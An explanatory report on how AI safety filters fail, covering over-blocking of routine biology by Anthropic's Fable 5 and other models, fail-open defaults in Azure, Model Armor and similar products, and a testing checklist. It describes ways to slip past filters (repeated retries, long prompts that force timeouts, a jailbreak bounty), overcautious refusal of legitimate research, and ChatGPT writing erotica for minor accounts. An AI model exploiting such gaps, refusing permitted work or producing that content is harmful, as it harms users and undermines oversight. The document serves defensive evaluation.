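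The broad biology filter was in use for about 40 days. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls, restored it on 1 July and narrowed the filter on 7 August. The suspension led to a stricter cybersecurity filter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

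For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should flag and retrained it on new data based on them. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks, which by then went to Claude Opus 5, dropped by about 85%. If nearly all biology queries had triggered a fallback before the update, about 15% still did afterward. The remaining fallbacks included queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable was still unsuitable for professional biology research.

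At the start of September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter in Claude Code. Part of this drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The announcement also reported 85% fewer flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which does not mean 85% fewer biology fallbacks overall.

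Neither figure shows how much better the classifiers became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because a higher threshold or a shorter list of forbidden tasks would also reduce interventions. Anthropic says the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content (content useful for both good and bad ends), but a reader would need its catch rate before and after the update to judge whether it now misses more of this content.

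### Why 5% of sessions isn't a false-block rate

Anthropic's 5% figure is the share of all sessions with at least one fallback, whereas a false-block rate is the share of harmless requests that are blocked. If few sessions are harmful, the filters interrupted at most about 5% of harmless sessions. But little can be inferred from the figure about single requests or any one subject.

Fable's classifiers check every request, as Anthropic explains on a help page. Suppose a harmless session has n requests and the filter flags each with probability f, independently of the others. The share of sessions with at least one flag is then

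1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

This share is 5% when f is 5% and a session has one request, when f is 0.26% and it has 20, or when f is 0.05% and it has 100. The same published figure can fit request-level rates that differ by a factor of 100. Real flags cluster in some sessions, which makes the conversion even less certain.

An average over sessions also hides differences between subjects. The shares in this table are invented:

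| Subject of session | Share of sessions | Sessions flagged | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Everything else | 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.5% |

The filter in this example blocks every biologist but still affects "less than 5% of sessions". Fable's real fallback rates varied in a similar way. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a report on independent tests of the model, gives different rates for different tests. The rate was 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark, so anyone who thought they were testing Fable there was getting the older model's help on every task.

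Even a false-block rate for biology alone would depend on who decides what is harmless. Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the content is outside what the classifier should cover, and it wants the classifier to cover dual-use virology. By that definition, a filter that blocks a vaccine researcher's dual-use virology work has worked correctly, although the researcher would call it a false block because it obstructed legitimate work.

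Anthropic's customers needed a test to discover that its biology filter was one-sided, although Anthropic itself did not. A customer could have run a sample of its own staff's requests and counted the fallbacks separately for each kind of work. Antipov reports that David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group, similarly tells security teams to measure how often AI refuses their legitimate tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another version of the same report, points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. Teams would therefore have to repeat the measurement.

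### Routine biology and disguised threats

Other AI systems also blocked routine biology before Fable 5 came out. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 61 routine research tasks and 46 disguised threats. Some models ran in two agent programs, which made 16 configurations, and each configuration attempted every task three times.

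The routine tasks came from published research, while the threats were fictional and hid the danger in attached data. One threat is a request for help producing a protein. The attached sequence is that of a toxin, but the prompt doesn't mention one. The prompt for one routine task does mention a toxin, because it is a request for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research.

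Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the threats. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than threats. LatchBio, which helped build the benchmark, says this held for all four providers. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which acted before the model could reason about the task. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%.

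A filter that blocks a larger share of benign items than of harmful ones has a negative Youden's J, as does a filter with swapped labels. Here the value is negative mostly because the researchers used words such as "pathogen" in the routine tasks and avoided them in the threats. A filter that reacts to such words therefore tends to block the routine tasks instead of the threats. The same filter might do well on undisguised threats, which the benchmark doesn't include.

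Across the 16 configurations, systems that refused more threats also refused more routine work (r = 0.91), as we'd expect if they differed mainly in their thresholds. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that a single trigger, the wording of the prompt, causes both kinds of refusal. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because half of the configurations used Anthropic models, and Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds. A large difference between providers could produce much of the correlation by itself.

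About 10% of the study's 5,136 runs produced no usable output and count as not blocked, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat higher. Wintermute and colleagues also chose routine tasks that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse, and they say that the right refusal rate depends on who has access to the system.

The researchers also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the threats, up from 13%. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the routine tasks, in addition to the 40% that the filter had blocked, so there is little evidence that extra reasoning helped it distinguish threats from routine tasks.

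False blocks are especially harmful for agents, because one refusal can ruin a task with many steps. If each step has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, a 30-step task has a 45% chance of at least one wrong block. Developers should therefore test whole tasks as well as single requests.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found a milder problem. Most generally available models refused only a minority of legitimate science questions, and those were mostly close to dangerous subjects. This is compatible with BioSecBench-Refusal, whose routine tasks are also close to dangerous subjects. At launch, however, Fable 5's filter also blocked everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

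Providers can improve on these results after release. According to LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, a later version of Grok 4.6 scored higher on the benchmark than any other model LatchBio had tested, and well above earlier versions. The score is a weighted sum of threats refused and routine tasks completed, so a model that refused everything would not get full marks.

### Names that stopped ChatGPT

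In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer". It would start an answer, break off, delete what it had written and show an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found in tests that typing that name or the names of two law professors anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same effect, which suggests that the filter checked answers as well as prompts.

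A list of forbidden names caused ChatGPT to stop responding. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists six of the names and notes that many belong to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It later admitted, in a statement reported in the AI Incident Database, that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" a name.

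Only a tiny share of requests can have contained one of these names, but the filter blocked every one that did. Someone raised the problem on Reddit on 26 November, and OpenAI fixed the entry for David Mayer around the start of December, so that block lasted at least several days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that other names still triggered the error afterwards.

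OpenAI may have meant to block some of these names, but a list of names doesn't distinguish between people who share a name. An article in the AI Incident Database (2024) gives the example of a teacher who wants ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a student named David Mayer. According to the same article, an attacker could also add a blocked name to a website to stop ChatGPT from processing the page.

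A random sample of harmless prompts would probably have missed the fault. If one prompt in a million contains the blocked name, a test with 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including it. A better test puts each entry on the blocklist into a few harmless prompts, such as a class list or a question about someone else with the same name. The developer also has to run this test in the finished product, because the filter affected only the ChatGPT apps and the same prompts would have worked through OpenAI's API.

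Replacing a model can cause similar trouble for one group of users. Techzine, a technology news site, reports complaints from a developer named Darcy that Google's Gemini had started blocking people as they described traumatic experiences. One affected app, InnerPiece, for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse, became unusable because users were told their experiences were too explicit. Other developers complained that Google had replaced the model without notice. Techzine's report relies on developers' accounts and gives no block rates. If the accounts are accurate, rerunning a few dozen harmless descriptions of abuse on the new model would have revealed the change.

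### Google's warning on every search result

On the morning of 31 January 2009, Google warned users that almost every page in its search results might harm their computer. Users who clicked on a result saw an error message instead of the page (Gaither, 2009, *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’*).

Google kept a list of addresses known to install malicious software, and labelled any search result that matched an entry. An employee added "/" to the list by mistake, and Google's software treated this entry as matching every web address. Google's statement, reprinted in *Google's Warning Message Sent by Mistake* (Needle, 2009), said that the errors began between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. Pacific time, as the update reached its servers in stages, and began to disappear between 7:10 and 7:25. Each user had the problem for about 40 minutes.

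Bambenek discovered the fault about 15 minutes after it began, when words such as "harmful" and "google" suddenly became popular on Twitter (Bambenek, 2009, *Google Search Engine's Malware Detection Broken*). Network engineers were discussing it on a mailing list 23 minutes after the first errors (Bambenek, 2009, *All Google Search Results*). Google's on-call engineers found the bad entry and restored the old list.

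Checking the new list against one harmless website would have caught the error, because the faulty entry matched every site. Releasing the update in stages didn't help, since it reached all users within 13 minutes. A staged release limits the damage only if a person or an automatic check examines the first stage before the next one starts.

### Cloudflare's bot score of zero

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. One of its products scores every request for how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on that score. The model that computes the score reads a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request that it uses to make its prediction. Cloudflare updates this file every few minutes to respond quickly to new bots.

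At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. The query that built its software's feature file then returned duplicate rows, which pushed the file past the software's limit of 200 features. The software normally used about 60. Customers on the new version of Cloudflare's proxy, which handles their traffic, got error pages because the proxy crashed. The old version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero (Cloudflare, 2025).

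The constant score caused large numbers of false blocks for customers on the old version who blocked bots. Those who didn't use the score noticed nothing. The effect depended on each customer's rule, just as a safety filter that gives every input the same score blocks everything at one threshold and nothing at another.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28. An automatic test detected a problem three minutes later, but finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so every five minutes the query could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack. They restored an old file at 14:30 and fixed the remaining problems by 17:06.

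Counting the features before release would have stopped this file. A more general test would load each new file on a separate machine, score a few stored requests from known people and bots, and reject the file if every request got the same score. Cloudflare has since said it will check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users.

### Why faults in one slice last longer

Google's and Cloudflare's faults lasted only minutes or hours because they affected so many people. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests per minute, and one in 1,000 wrongly blocked requests leads to a complaint. If the filter blocks everything, the operator gets about one complaint a minute. If it blocks only requests that contain a certain name, and one request in 10,000 does, the first complaint takes about a week on average to arrive and may look like an isolated mistake.

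An operator who monitors only the overall block rate can miss a filter that blocks everything in a small slice of traffic. If a filter that normally blocks 5% of requests starts blocking everything in a slice that makes up 0.1% of traffic, the overall rate rises only to 5.095%. In an hour with 40,000 requests, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 0.11 percentage points, so the operator wouldn't notice the increase. If the operator tracked that slice separately, the jump from 5% to 100% would be obvious after a few dozen requests.

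Users also can't report blocks they don't see. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards for requests about developing advanced language models, so a user who got a worse answer had no easy way to know that a filter was responsible. After complaints, Anthropic's developer account announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead, and told users how to report mistakes. Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the announcement.

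Cloudflare's fault was easy to notice partly because a score of zero made its customers' rules block people. If the old software had instead given all traffic a score typical of humans, the same bad file would have let every bot through, and visitors would have had no reason to complain.

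## Filters that let harmful material through in production

A filter can let everything through even when its model works correctly. If the filter crashes or responds too slowly, the software that called it has to pass or block the request without a result, and many products pass it by default. In other cases, the filter correctly flags harmful material, but another part of the system delivers it anyway.

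### What happens to a request without a verdict

Suppose someone asks a company's chatbot for working malware. The software sends the request to a filter and waits up to two seconds for a result. Normally the filter labels the request harmful and the software blocks it. If the filter is too overloaded to respond in time, software that fails open sends the request to the model, which may or may not refuse, while software that fails closed returns an error. The same default applies to any request that times out, including one for a soup recipe.

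During an outage, any filter therefore either allows everything or blocks everything. The table shows one hour of traffic at 1,000 requests per minute, 0.1% of them harmful.

| | Harmful requests passed (of 60) | Benign requests blocked (of 59,940) |
|---|---|---|
| Working filter, no outage | 12 | 2,997 |
| Outage, failing open | 60 | 0 |
| Outage, failing closed | 0 | 59,940 |

Heavy traffic is a likely cause of such outages. According to the tianpan.co blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), teams usually give the guard model only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the guard gets overloaded first. Running several checks one after another also makes timeouts more likely because their delays add up, while parallel checks take only as long as the slowest one.

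Fine-tuning can leave a guard model unable to produce readable verdicts, as happened to Granite Guardian. Every request then goes without a readable verdict until someone replaces the model, which can take much longer than an outage lasts.

### Defaults in current products

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. If its content filter is down or too slow, a request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the success code 200 and looks normal except for an error object in the `content_filter_results` field. Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. An application that doesn't will show the unfiltered answer as if it had passed the filter.

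The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* page already described the same default, but its example calls the field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". A developer who copied the old name may be checking a field that the service no longer returns, and would then never find the error.

Google's screening service, Model Armor, also fails open when developers use it through the company's agent platform. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists three situations in which the platform continues without screening: Model Armor is unreachable, it has an internal error, or it isn't available in the region that handles the request. The third is a setup mistake that can last indefinitely. A similar mistake, using a region that has Model Armor but not the customer's template (a saved set of filter settings), makes the request fail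 with an error instead.

*Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide by Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, warns that a normal answer with no sign of a block doesn't prove that screening took place. It recommends logging skipped checks separately from checks that found no problem.

OpenAI's Guardrails library adds checks to an application's calls to a model. If a check fails to run, the library by default reports that the check found nothing. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure, so a developer who mistypes the name of a guard model could release an always-allow filter without seeing an error. The guide calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", which is confusing because engineers usually call a device fail-safe if a fault puts it in its safe state. Developers who want an error have to turn on "Fail-Secure Mode".

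Customers of Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which relays requests between applications and models, choose whether to block or only flag each category of harm. That choice also determines what happens when the guard model doesn't respond. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the gateway then blocks the request if at least one category is set to "block", but lets it through unchecked if categories are only set to "flag".

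NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails tends to block content when a guard model gives no usable answer. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* documents a function that returns "harmful" when it can't parse the guard's answer, so a small configuration error can make the filter block everything. A guard model that reasons before answering may also run out of tokens before it gives a verdict. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* says the toolkit then logs a warning and typically treats the empty answer as unsafe. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, while the example for reasoning guards sets 2,048. A guard that usually needs 1,500 tokens would therefore block nearly everything at the default limit.

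Smaller vendors also differ in how they handle faults, and some products have separate settings for different faults. LangWatch replaces a model's answer with an error message if its check on the answer fails. Fiddler, when used through the LiteLLM gateway, blocks requests if its server is unreachable but passes them if an internal check fails. Cisco's DefenseClaw, a security tool for AI agents, has one setting for an unreachable server and another for malformed replies, and both fail open by default.

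| Product | Why there is no verdict | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Filter down or too slow | Pass |
| Model Armor on Google's agent platform | Unreachable, internal error or not in the region | Pass |
| Model Armor on Google's agent platform | Template missing in the region | Request fails |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Check fails to run | Pass |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Guard model doesn't respond | Depends on the customer's chosen action |
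| NeMo Guardrails | Empty or unreadable answer | Usually block |
| LangWatch, checks on answers | Service down or returns an error | Block |
| Fiddler through LiteLLM | Server unreachable | Block |
| Fiddler through LiteLLM | Internal check fails | Pass |
| DefenseClaw | Server unreachable or reply malformed | Pass |

### Correct verdicts that blocked nothing

Anthropic found a different kind of fault while testing an early version of its constitutional classifiers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. One report at first seemed to have succeeded because of an implementation error. The output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 English words, after the flag.

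The classifier flagged these answers correctly, but the system still delivered them to participants. An evaluator who calculated the catch rate from the classifier's verdicts would have counted them as caught. The failure was visible only in what participants received, which is why Sharma and colleagues recommend attacking the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

Streaming, where users see an answer while the model is still writing it, makes such gaps hard to avoid. Cloudflare checks streamed answers on both of its interfaces. One logs the result but delivers the whole answer whatever the check finds. The other holds the answer until the check is complete, so the user loses streaming. NeMo Guardrails checks answers in chunks of 200 tokens by default, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*. If an application shows each chunk before its check finishes, a user could see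 more harmful text than Anthropic's error let through.

A filter also blocks nothing if it is set only to log. Google Cloud's command for turning on Model Armor across a project only starts inspection, and developers need a different setting to block anything. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, recommends starting in a similar "Audit" mode to see what the filter would catch. This is sensible, but the filter allows everything until someone changes the setting.

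Another customer's filter worked only in the test interface. The customer reported on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, that a custom filter attached to a model on Azure blocked content when they tried the model directly but did nothing when an agent called the same model. According to the reply, the customer's setup was probably fine, but the agent's route to the model might not enforce the filter. Testing in the interface would have given accurate rates for the filter without revealing that it wasn't applied for the agent's users.

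### Incidents at Instagram, ChatGPT and Gmail

On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world complained that Reels, its feed of short videos, was full of real violence. 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence* quotes one user who had seen about 70 murders that day. The next day, Meta, which owns Instagram, said it had fixed an error that caused the feed to recommend videos it shouldn't have.

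Meta gave no details of the cause, but CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* reports that the videos carried a "sensitive content" label. This suggests that Instagram's detector flagged them but the step that keeps such videos out of recommendations failed. If so, the fault resembles Anthropic's 128-token error. The Korea Times (2025) reports that some users had even switched on the setting meant to filter sensitive content.

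The number of people affected and the exact start of the problem are uncertain. 404 Media dates the change only to "the last few days" before its report. Matthew Furman, who runs more than 40 accounts that post graphic content, gave one measure of the scale. He told CBS News that posts from months earlier suddenly went viral, and estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers that day.

Users noticed quickly because their feeds suddenly showed them things they hadn't looked for. A smaller, steadier flow of harmful material attracted less attention. In a later investigation, CBS News found more than 300 accounts that Instagram recommended even though it had already flagged some of their posts as sensitive.

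TechCrunch's *OpenAI is fixing a ‘bug’ that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations* (2025) describes tests by journalists in which ChatGPT wrote graphic erotica for accounts registered to minors, sometimes encouraging the user to ask for something more explicit. The accounts had ages from 13 to 17, and ChatGPT refused the opening request only once, according to Preston and Lawler (2025), in *Openai Archive*. OpenAI confirmed the bug, said its policies forbid such answers for users under 18, and began deploying a fix.

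These tests can't show how many real minors got such answers, or for how long. It is also unclear whether a filter failed, the model failed to refuse, or the system didn't use the account's age. But the system came close to always allowing this kind of request from minors. Tests with adult accounts wouldn't have revealed this, and user complaints probably wouldn't have either, because a teenager who asks for erotica and gets it has little reason to complain.

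Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) reports high failure rates in spam checking on 24 January 2026, from 13:02 to 17:55 UTC. Gmail kept delivering mail but put a banner on affected messages saying it hadn't scanned them. This is failing open with a warning, which gives the recipient a chance to be careful. It works for email because a person reads the message before acting on it, whereas an AI agent might ignore the banner and follow instructions in the message.

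If Gmail had failed closed, holding back mail it couldn't scan, some messages could have arrived nearly five hours late. After spam checking recovered, some messages still arrived up to ten minutes late, according to Google (2026), and TechSpot reported that delays of about this length caused one-time login codes to expire before people could use them.

### Why these failures take longer to notice

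When a filter stops blocking, complaints usually fall, so an operator who judged it by complaints would think it had improved. Suppose again that one wrong block in 1,000 leads to a complaint. In the example with 60,000 requests an hour, the working filter causes about three complaints an hour. That number rises to 60 if the filter fails closed and drops to zero if it fails open.

The number of blocks is more informative. In the same example, it would drop from about 3,045 an hour to zero, and an operator who watches for drops as well as rises would easily notice. But if the filter never ran, there is no earlier number to compare with. A partial failure is also easy to overlook. If 5% of requests lose their verdicts, the filter makes about 150 fewer blocks an hour, which could be mistaken for an ordinary change in traffic. The share of requests without a verdict shows this failure more clearly,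 because it rises from zero to 5%.

Operators therefore need to count missing verdicts directly, which some products make difficult. When customers set LangWatch to fail open, it logs a warning but doesn't add a dedicated marker to its record of the request.

Even an operator who notices fewer blocks may not know why. In early 2026, jaehyung1.lee (2026), a customer at LG Electronics, asked Microsoft why Azure's filter was giving lower severity ratings to prompts it had previously blocked. The customer asked whether the filter had become more accurate, had become less sensitive, or had changed only temporarily. All three reduce the number of blocks, so an operator has to test the filter with items already known to be harmful or benign to tell them apart. Sending a known harmful request through the live system every few minutes would also reveal a filter that has stopped running or never started.

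### When to fail open and when to fail closed

The main argument for failing open is that it keeps the service available. TrueFoundry recommends ignoring filter errors at first so that an outage at a filter provider doesn't take down the customer's application, and failing closed only when strict compliance requires it. The risk of an outage grows with the number of filters. If a request needs verdicts from five filters, each available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent, all five are available only 99.5% of the time. Failing closed would then block everything for about 3.6 hours a month. Running the filters in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce this downtime, because each request still needs all five verdicts.

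The costs of always allowing and always blocking, from the section on harmful traffic, give a more exact answer, because those are the only options without a verdict. With p as the base rate, M as the cost of a miss and B as the cost of a wrong block, failing closed is better if

M/B > (1 − p)/p.

If 0.1% of requests are harmful, blocking all requests during a filter outage is better than allowing them all only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a wrong block. The working filter is worth running once that ratio reaches 62. An operator who puts the ratio at 200 should therefore run the filter but fail open (allow all requests) during an outage, and one who puts it at 2,000 should fail closed (block all requests). Failing open is consistent with running a filter, because the alternative during an outage is to block everyone.

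If the model refuses harmful requests well by itself, M is lower, because a harmful request that gets past the filter often does no harm. If a blocked user can try again a few minutes later, B is lower. An agent about to delete files can usually wait for the filter or ask a person with little trouble, while a wrong deletion may be permanent, so failing closed makes more sense.

This calculation assumes that requests without a verdict are no more likely to be harmful than other requests. That is reasonable if a server is down, but not if the request itself caused the failure. In the protein test by Ali and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge toxins about 11.5 times as often as harmless sequences. If the same ratio held in live traffic where 0.1% of requests were harmful, blocking requests without a verdict would be worthwhile once a miss was 87 times as bad as a wrong block, rather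 than 999 times.

It can therefore make sense to pass requests when the filter is unreachable and block them when its answer is empty or unreadable. Fiddler's defaults are closer to the reverse. Its internal checks can also fail because of heavy load, which has little to do with the request, but an operator should find out whether load or the request itself causes more of these failures before keeping the default for them.

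Attackers can also exploit a filter that fails open. If a filter fails on 1% of requests at random, someone who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through unchecked. An attacker may do better by finding inputs that make the filter time out. Cloudflare notes that its guard takes longer on large requests, so very long prompts are an obvious choice.

The choice between failing open and failing closed matters more for stronger filters. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of harmful requests and blocks 0.05% of benign ones, but returns no verdict on 1% of each. Failing open raises its miss rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, while failing closed raises its false-block rate from 0.05% to about 1.05%. The working filter's miss rate would rise only from 20% to 20.8% if it failed open. For a filter meant to stop determined attackers from building weapons, an elevenfold increase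 in misses would undo much of the work that went into training it.

The time it takes to notice a failure also affects the choice. Suppose that users' complaints would end a fail-closed outage after one hour, but a fail-open outage would last ten hours. At a base rate of 0.1%, failing closed is then better once a miss is about 180 times as bad as a wrong block, counting the extra misses and wrong blocks compared with the working filter. An alarm for missing verdicts would shorten the fail-open outage and bring the figure back towards 999.

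## A test to run before release

A filter can do well on a test set and still block nothing in production if an app bypasses it or a timeout lets every request through. It can also work at launch and fail after someone replaces the model whose activations it uses. Developers therefore need several checks, starting with whether the filter is connected, because there is little point in measuring its catch rate precisely if it isn't.

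| Step | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Send known-harmful and known-harmless controls through the full production path | A disconnected filter, swapped labels, the same verdict for everything |
| 2. Compare the filter with always-block and always-allow on the same data | A score that rewards a constant verdict, errors in the scoring code |
| 3. Set a minimum for each class and slice, and judge it by the confidence bound | A filter that is one-sided on some items, a good result due to luck |
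| 4. Inspect the spread of scores | A badly placed threshold, scores that don't separate the classes |
| 5. Inject timeouts and malformed outputs | Unintended failing open or failing closed |
| 6. Run silently on live traffic and compare the flag rate with the predicted one | Traffic that the test set doesn't represent |
| 7. Repeat after every change to the filter, threshold or underlying model | Faults that an update introduces |

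Before seeing any results, the developer should write down the required rates and what the system should do when the filter fails. Relaxing a requirement is tempting once a filter has narrowly missed it.

### Controls on both sides

A control is a test item whose correct verdict nobody disputes, such as a request for a soup recipe or for instructions to build a bomb. The developer sends about ten harmful and ten harmless controls through every route users have, including the website, the phone app and any agents. The developer records what the user would receive, not just what the filter logged, because the system may not act on a correct verdict, as with the 128 extra tokens in Anthropic's test.

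A set of 20 controls, ten that should be blocked and ten that should be allowed, is too small to measure error rates. It will still catch a filter that gives every item the same answer, because that filter gets ten of them wrong. A filter that blocks half of all items at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right.

Email operators have long used controls of both kinds. A mail server can look up a sender's network address in a shared blocklist and reject the message if the list returns an entry. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) specifies that lists of ordinary internet addresses must contain 127.0.0.2 and must not contain 127.0.0.1. If 127.0.0.2 is missing, the list may be empty or defunct. If 127.0.0.1 is present, the list may be returning an entry for every query, which would make the server reject all mail. Levine advises operators to repeat the check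 periodically and not to use a list that fails it.

*DNSBL Practice* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) reports that both failures have happened in email blocklists. Some operators listed the whole internet when they shut down, to force mail administrators to stop using their lists. Tens of thousands of sites use the popular lists, but administrators don't monitor them well.

The well-known tests for antivirus programs and spam filters check only whether they block what they should. The EICAR test file is a harmless 68-byte program that antivirus products treat as a virus. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) describes it as a way to check that security software is installed and active. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. Apache SpamAssassin's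 *The GTUBE* provides the equivalent for spam, a line of text that filters should flag in any email. A scanner or spam filter that blocks everything would pass these tests, so users also need to check that an ordinary file or message gets through.

AI developers can make the filter block one meaningless phrase, then send that phrase as a test. This is useful if the model itself refuses the harmful test prompts, because a refusal then doesn't show whether the filter acted. But blocking the phrase shows only that the filter is connected, since a special rule can catch the phrase even if the classifier catches nothing else.

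EICAR also offers its file inside a zip archive, and inside an archive within an archive, to test how deeply a scanner checks archives. A developer can similarly put a control at the end of a long document, or after the application's standard instructions, to check whether the filter truncates its input.

### Constant filters as baselines

Next, the developer runs the filter on a labelled test set, then replaces it with a program that always answers "harmful", which should block every example, and another that always answers "harmless", which should block none. Any other result points to an error in the scoring code or to requests bypassing the filter. If the real filter's accuracy or F1 is barely higher than that of the better of these two programs, that score is no evidence that the filter works.

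If the test covers the whole system, the always-allow run also measures how often the model refuses on its own. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, Claude refused 14% of jailbreak attempts alone and over 95% with their classifiers, so the classifiers added about 81 percentage points.

### Minimums and sample sizes

The developer then checks the catch rate and false-block rate against the requirements, separately for harmful, ordinary benign and hard benign items, and for each important slice. Sharma and colleagues similarly chose thresholds to catch the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on false blocks. The false-block rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns, reach at most 5% on single WildChat queries, and rise by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a hard benign set.

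A filter can meet a requirement by luck, so the developer should compare the requirement with a confidence bound instead of the measured rate. Suppose the filter blocks none of n independent benign items. If its true false-block rate is F, the chance of this result is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for F gives the 95% upper bound,

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 benign items without a single false block. If there are false blocks, it takes more:

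| False blocks | Items needed for a 5% limit | For a 1% limit | For a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

A test with only 3,000 items rejects many good filters. A filter whose actual false-block rate is 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a false block. With 30,000 items, the developer can accept up to 20 false blocks, and the same filter passes 92% of the time.

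Realistic harmful items are harder to collect, so many harmful sets are small. The next table gives 95% lower bounds on the true catch rate.

| Harmful items | If the filter catches all of them | If it catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 49% |
| 20 | 86% | 60% |
| 50 | 94% | 68% |
| 100 | 97% | 72% |
| 200 | 98.5% | 75% |

A test with 50 harmful items is too small to show that a filter catches 95% of harmful items in general, even if the filter catches all 50. Anthropic's two-stage filter for agent actions missed nine of 52 real dangerous actions (17%), so its true miss rate could be as high as 28%.

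These bounds assume the items are independent. If a developer writes ten versions of each of 300 prompts, and the filter treats all ten versions alike, the 3,000 items contain only as much information as 300. Zero false blocks would then show that the false-block rate is below 1%, not 0.1%.

If a filter must pass on every slice, testing more slices doesn't make it easier for a bad filter to pass. A filter whose true rate violates the requirement on one slice has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice, and so at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test. But more slices give a good filter more chances to fail by bad luck, so each slice needs enough items.

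### Inspecting scores and breaking the filter

The developer plots the scores of the harmful, ordinary benign and hard benign items on one axis and marks the threshold. A single spike, or heavy overlap between harmful and benign scores, suggests a separation fault, while two distinct groups on the same side of the threshold suggest a threshold fault.

The plot can also show that a filter has passed by a narrow margin. If many benign scores lie just below the threshold, a small shift after an update would block them. The developer can check this by moving the threshold slightly and recalculating both rates. If the working filter's scores follow a bell curve, lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation raises the false-block rate from 5% to about 13%.

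The developer then replaces the filter with a stand-in program that fails on purpose. The program gives no answer, answers too late, or returns an error code, an empty reply, half a reply, a refusal or an unknown label. For each fault, the developer sends one harmful and one harmless control request and checks whether the system does what the written plan says. They should also check that someone gets an alarm. A separate test with heavy traffic shows how many requests the real filter can handle before it starts to time out.

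### A silent run on live traffic

In a silent run, also called a shadow deployment, the filter scores live requests but blocks none. The developer compares the share of requests it flags with the share predicted from the test, Hp + F(1 − p), where H is the catch rate, F the false-block rate and p the harmful share of traffic. A large difference suggests that the benign test items don't resemble real requests, or that the live system passes text to the filter in a different form than the test did.

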